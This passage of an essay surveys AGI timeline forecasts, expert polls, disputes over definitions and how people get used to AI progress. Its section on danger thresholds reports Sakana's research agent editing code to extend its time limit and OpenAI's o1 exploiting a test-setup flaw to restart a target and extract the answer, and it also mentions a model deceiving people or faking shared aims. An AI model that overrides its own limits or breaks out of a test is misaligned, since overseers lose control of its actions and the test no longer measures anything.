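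The article's evidence that AI was already speeding up science has held up less well, because it relied on a paper about materials scientists that MIT disowned in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data. The claim about invisibility doesn't depend on that paper, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives it some support. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about surveys of AI researchers, reports that the public expected less progress than experts did on 71 percent of the panel's questions. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, compared with 10 percent for the median member of the public.

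In 2018 the public expected human-level AI to arrive decades sooner than researchers did, but in the panel the public expects less progress than experts do. This is probably because people draw on science fiction when asked about "human-level" AI and think about their own jobs when asked about work hours, though they may instead have changed their minds.

### Researchers' dates

AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. The dates below are the years by which respondents' combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance.

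| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The combined forecast for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) shows that the forecast date barely moved over the first six years. It then moved 12 years closer in the survey that followed ChatGPT's release.

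Some of the 12-year jump may reflect a change in who responded. AI Impacts had previously invited researchers from two conferences, but for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) it invited them from six publication venues. Changes in wording can't explain the jump, because the questions were nearly the same as before.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before most of the milestones of the past two years. According to Portfolio, only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. For both reasons, a fuller survey today would probably give an earlier date than 2042.

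Researchers also became more worried. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. They disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34 percent preferring a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one, and 29 percent the current one.

An earlier poll complicates the trend. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts put even odds on human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, much the same as the answers from 2024. However, Müller and Bostrom polled a different mix of experts and asked about AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than beating people at everything. Someone who compared only this earlier poll with the 2016 survey would have concluded that human-level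 AI was moving further away.

### Forecasters who moved later

Some forecasts have recently moved later. Metaculus has long run a question on when someone will announce the first general AI system. In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours wrote that the median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020 but had since moved up to 2031. By late July 2026, the median was October 2032, about six years away, just as it had been 18 months earlier.

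The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later still. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

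By April the forecast dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) They now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August, and then METR published its report on Anthropic.

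### November 2026

On November 10, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. The term means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given the superhuman researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to thezvi.

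The team estimated the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's findings, the median was February 2027.

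The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of that data. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied at less than 4 percent. An observation that unlikely might mean that the model is wrong, and the team looked for faults in it. But the observation itself might be wrong, and Ord's lower figure for the speed-up is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

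Thezvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Naam disagrees with the revisions altogether and thinks forecasters should rely on the companies' records of real work.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

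These forecasts are about different things:

| Who forecast it, and when | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
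| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 |

Metaculus's weaker question requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, solve a hard set of Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after a limited amount of play. The stronger question adds a two-hour Turing test in which experts try to expose the machine, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A huge advance in mathematics or coding would hardly affect how soon a robot can build the car. The weaker question also needs someone to run the right kind of Turing test on the right system, so AI may be able to meet the definition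 well before anyone confirms it.

Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once people define their terms. It is consistent to expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and robots to master every manual job decades later. Thezvi adds that people mix up when someone builds a system, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change what happens.

The AI Impacts researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts must disagree about more than definitions. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would also beat nearly all professionals at office work, so it can't arrive before AI that beats those professionals. Yet the AI Impacts researchers expect such a machine in 2042, eight years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI that beats professionals.

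The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates in 2024 is stranger still. AI Impacts assigns each question to respondents at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researcher. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Researchers seem to give a much later date when they think about whole jobs, perhaps because they picture everything a surgeon or a teacher does in a day. Their dates are useful for tracking changes in opinion, but they are a poor guide to when AI will reach either milestone.

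Differing definitions of "AGI" make it harder to agree on whether it has been reached. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent of the 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. Cybernews had defined it as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, yet 52.4 percent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about the whole field. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* gives a much stricter standard, ten tasks that Gary Marcus devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. AI would have to do them as well as the best human experts, and they include two that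 most well-trained people couldn't do, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

### Do people raise the bar?

Some disagreements about a definition begin only after AI has met it. In this pattern, called the AI effect, people stop thinking that a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence in the 1970s as "whatever machines haven't done yet".

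Setting a harder test after AI passes the old one is sometimes right. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could only play chess, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

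In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would play his imitation game, now called the Turing test, so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In Jones and Bergen's study, questioners correctly identified the machine only 27 percent of the time when GPT-4.5 adopted a persona. That result meets the threshold Turing set, about 25 years later than he predicted.

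The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test "is a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He thinks the benchmark has moved because what it takes to convince people changes. Jones and Bergen's results partly support his view. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, fooled people 23 percent of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled them only 36 percent of the time, so a large part of its success came from acting like a particular sort of person.

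Critics also made this objection long before any machine passed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass the test just by looking up answers. People who held this view in 1981 and repeated it in 2025 haven't moved the goalposts, though the accusation is fairer against those who first noticed the test's faults after GPT-4.5 passed it.

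### When the bar is for danger

Scott Alexander applied the same idea to dangerous behavior in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He begins with two incidents. An automated research system from the Japanese company Sakana ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. OpenAI's o1 model, code-named Strawberry, attempted a hacking exercise in which the target had failed to start. The model found a mistake in OpenAI's test setup, used it to start a new copy of the target, and made that copy output the answer.

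Alexander doesn't think either incident was very frightening. But he finds it interesting that people in 2010 would have said an AI was dangerous if it lied to users to reach its goals, edited its own code, or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024, AI had done some version of all of these, and most people were no more worried. Each behavior first appeared in a minor form with an ordinary explanation, so there was never an obvious moment for people to change their minds.

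Reactions to the Hugging Face attack partly fit this pattern. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the attack showed "incompetence on both sides" because nobody had properly isolated the test. Marcus thinks that ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. They may both be right about the cause, but that is limited reassurance because companies will misconfigure other tests. Unlike in the usual pattern, the attack did frighten people, and OpenAI stopped some of its training afterwards.

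Some people who want a pause in AI development have proposed "retroactive if-then commitments" as a remedy. Companies would ask what commitments a careful person would have written in 2020, check which of the conditions AI has since met, and act as if they had signed those commitments then. One likely condition is that a model deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Supporters want companies to stop development until safety researchers at least agree on which safeguards AI needs and companies have put them in place. They care little whether a model strictly met each condition, because they think a company should hold back a system that looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

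Promises from 2020 are appealing because nobody then had a model to release or a share price to protect. But most of them were never written down, so someone has to imagine them now, knowing what has happened. A person who wants a pause will remember the conditions that AI has met and forget the ones it hasn't. Requiring agreement among researchers could also make the pause endless, because they are so evenly split over whether development should go faster or slower.

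The proposal works better with conditions that people published, such as Etzioni's canaries. Even then, passing a test may show that it measured less than its author thought, as Hofstadter found with chess. A company that disregards an old condition for this reason should say what the test failed to measure and name a better test before the next model is ready. Marcus and Brundage listed their ten tasks in December 2024 for a bet that runs to the end of 2027, so anyone can check whether Marcus later asks for more.

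People sometimes lower the bar instead. In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This may have been a good judgment, but it has the same drawback as raising the bar. When forecasters change a threshold after seeing what a model can do, it is hard to tell later whether they were right.

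### Getting used to gradual change

Even people who keep the same standard may stop noticing progress. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that capabilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier were now "footnotes in product updates". They thought this made it hard to judge how fast AI was improving. Seth offers a mathematical reason for a similar mistake. From any point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future looks impossibly steep, so people in any year will see earlier advances as trivial and think a critical point has just arrived.

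The best evidence on how people get used to gradual change comes from climate research, not studies of AI. Frances Moore and colleagues analyzed more than two billion US Twitter posts in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for their area and the time of year, but they posted less if the same unusual temperatures kept coming back. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather depends on roughly the past two to eight years, so it shifts as the climate slowly warms.

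However, people didn't seem to mind the weather any less. Their posts were still more negative in extreme temperatures, even after they had stopped remarking on the weather. If AI is similar, a lack of public discussion would be poor evidence that people feel comfortable with it. Pew's figures do show that about half of Americans are still more concerned than excited about AI, while many of them use chatbots every day.

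Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether presenting a trend differently changes how serious it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures slowly rising. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year, which reflected the same warming. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures.

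Further experiments suggested that this was because people who saw the lake data tended to perceive a sudden shift in the winters, even though the warming was gradual. An announcement that a model has passed a test might have the same effect, making people pay attention to progress that they would ignore as a rising score. It might also leave them thinking that AI became dangerous that day. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with AI, though it would be easy to show one group a rising benchmark score and another a list of tests that models had passed or failed.
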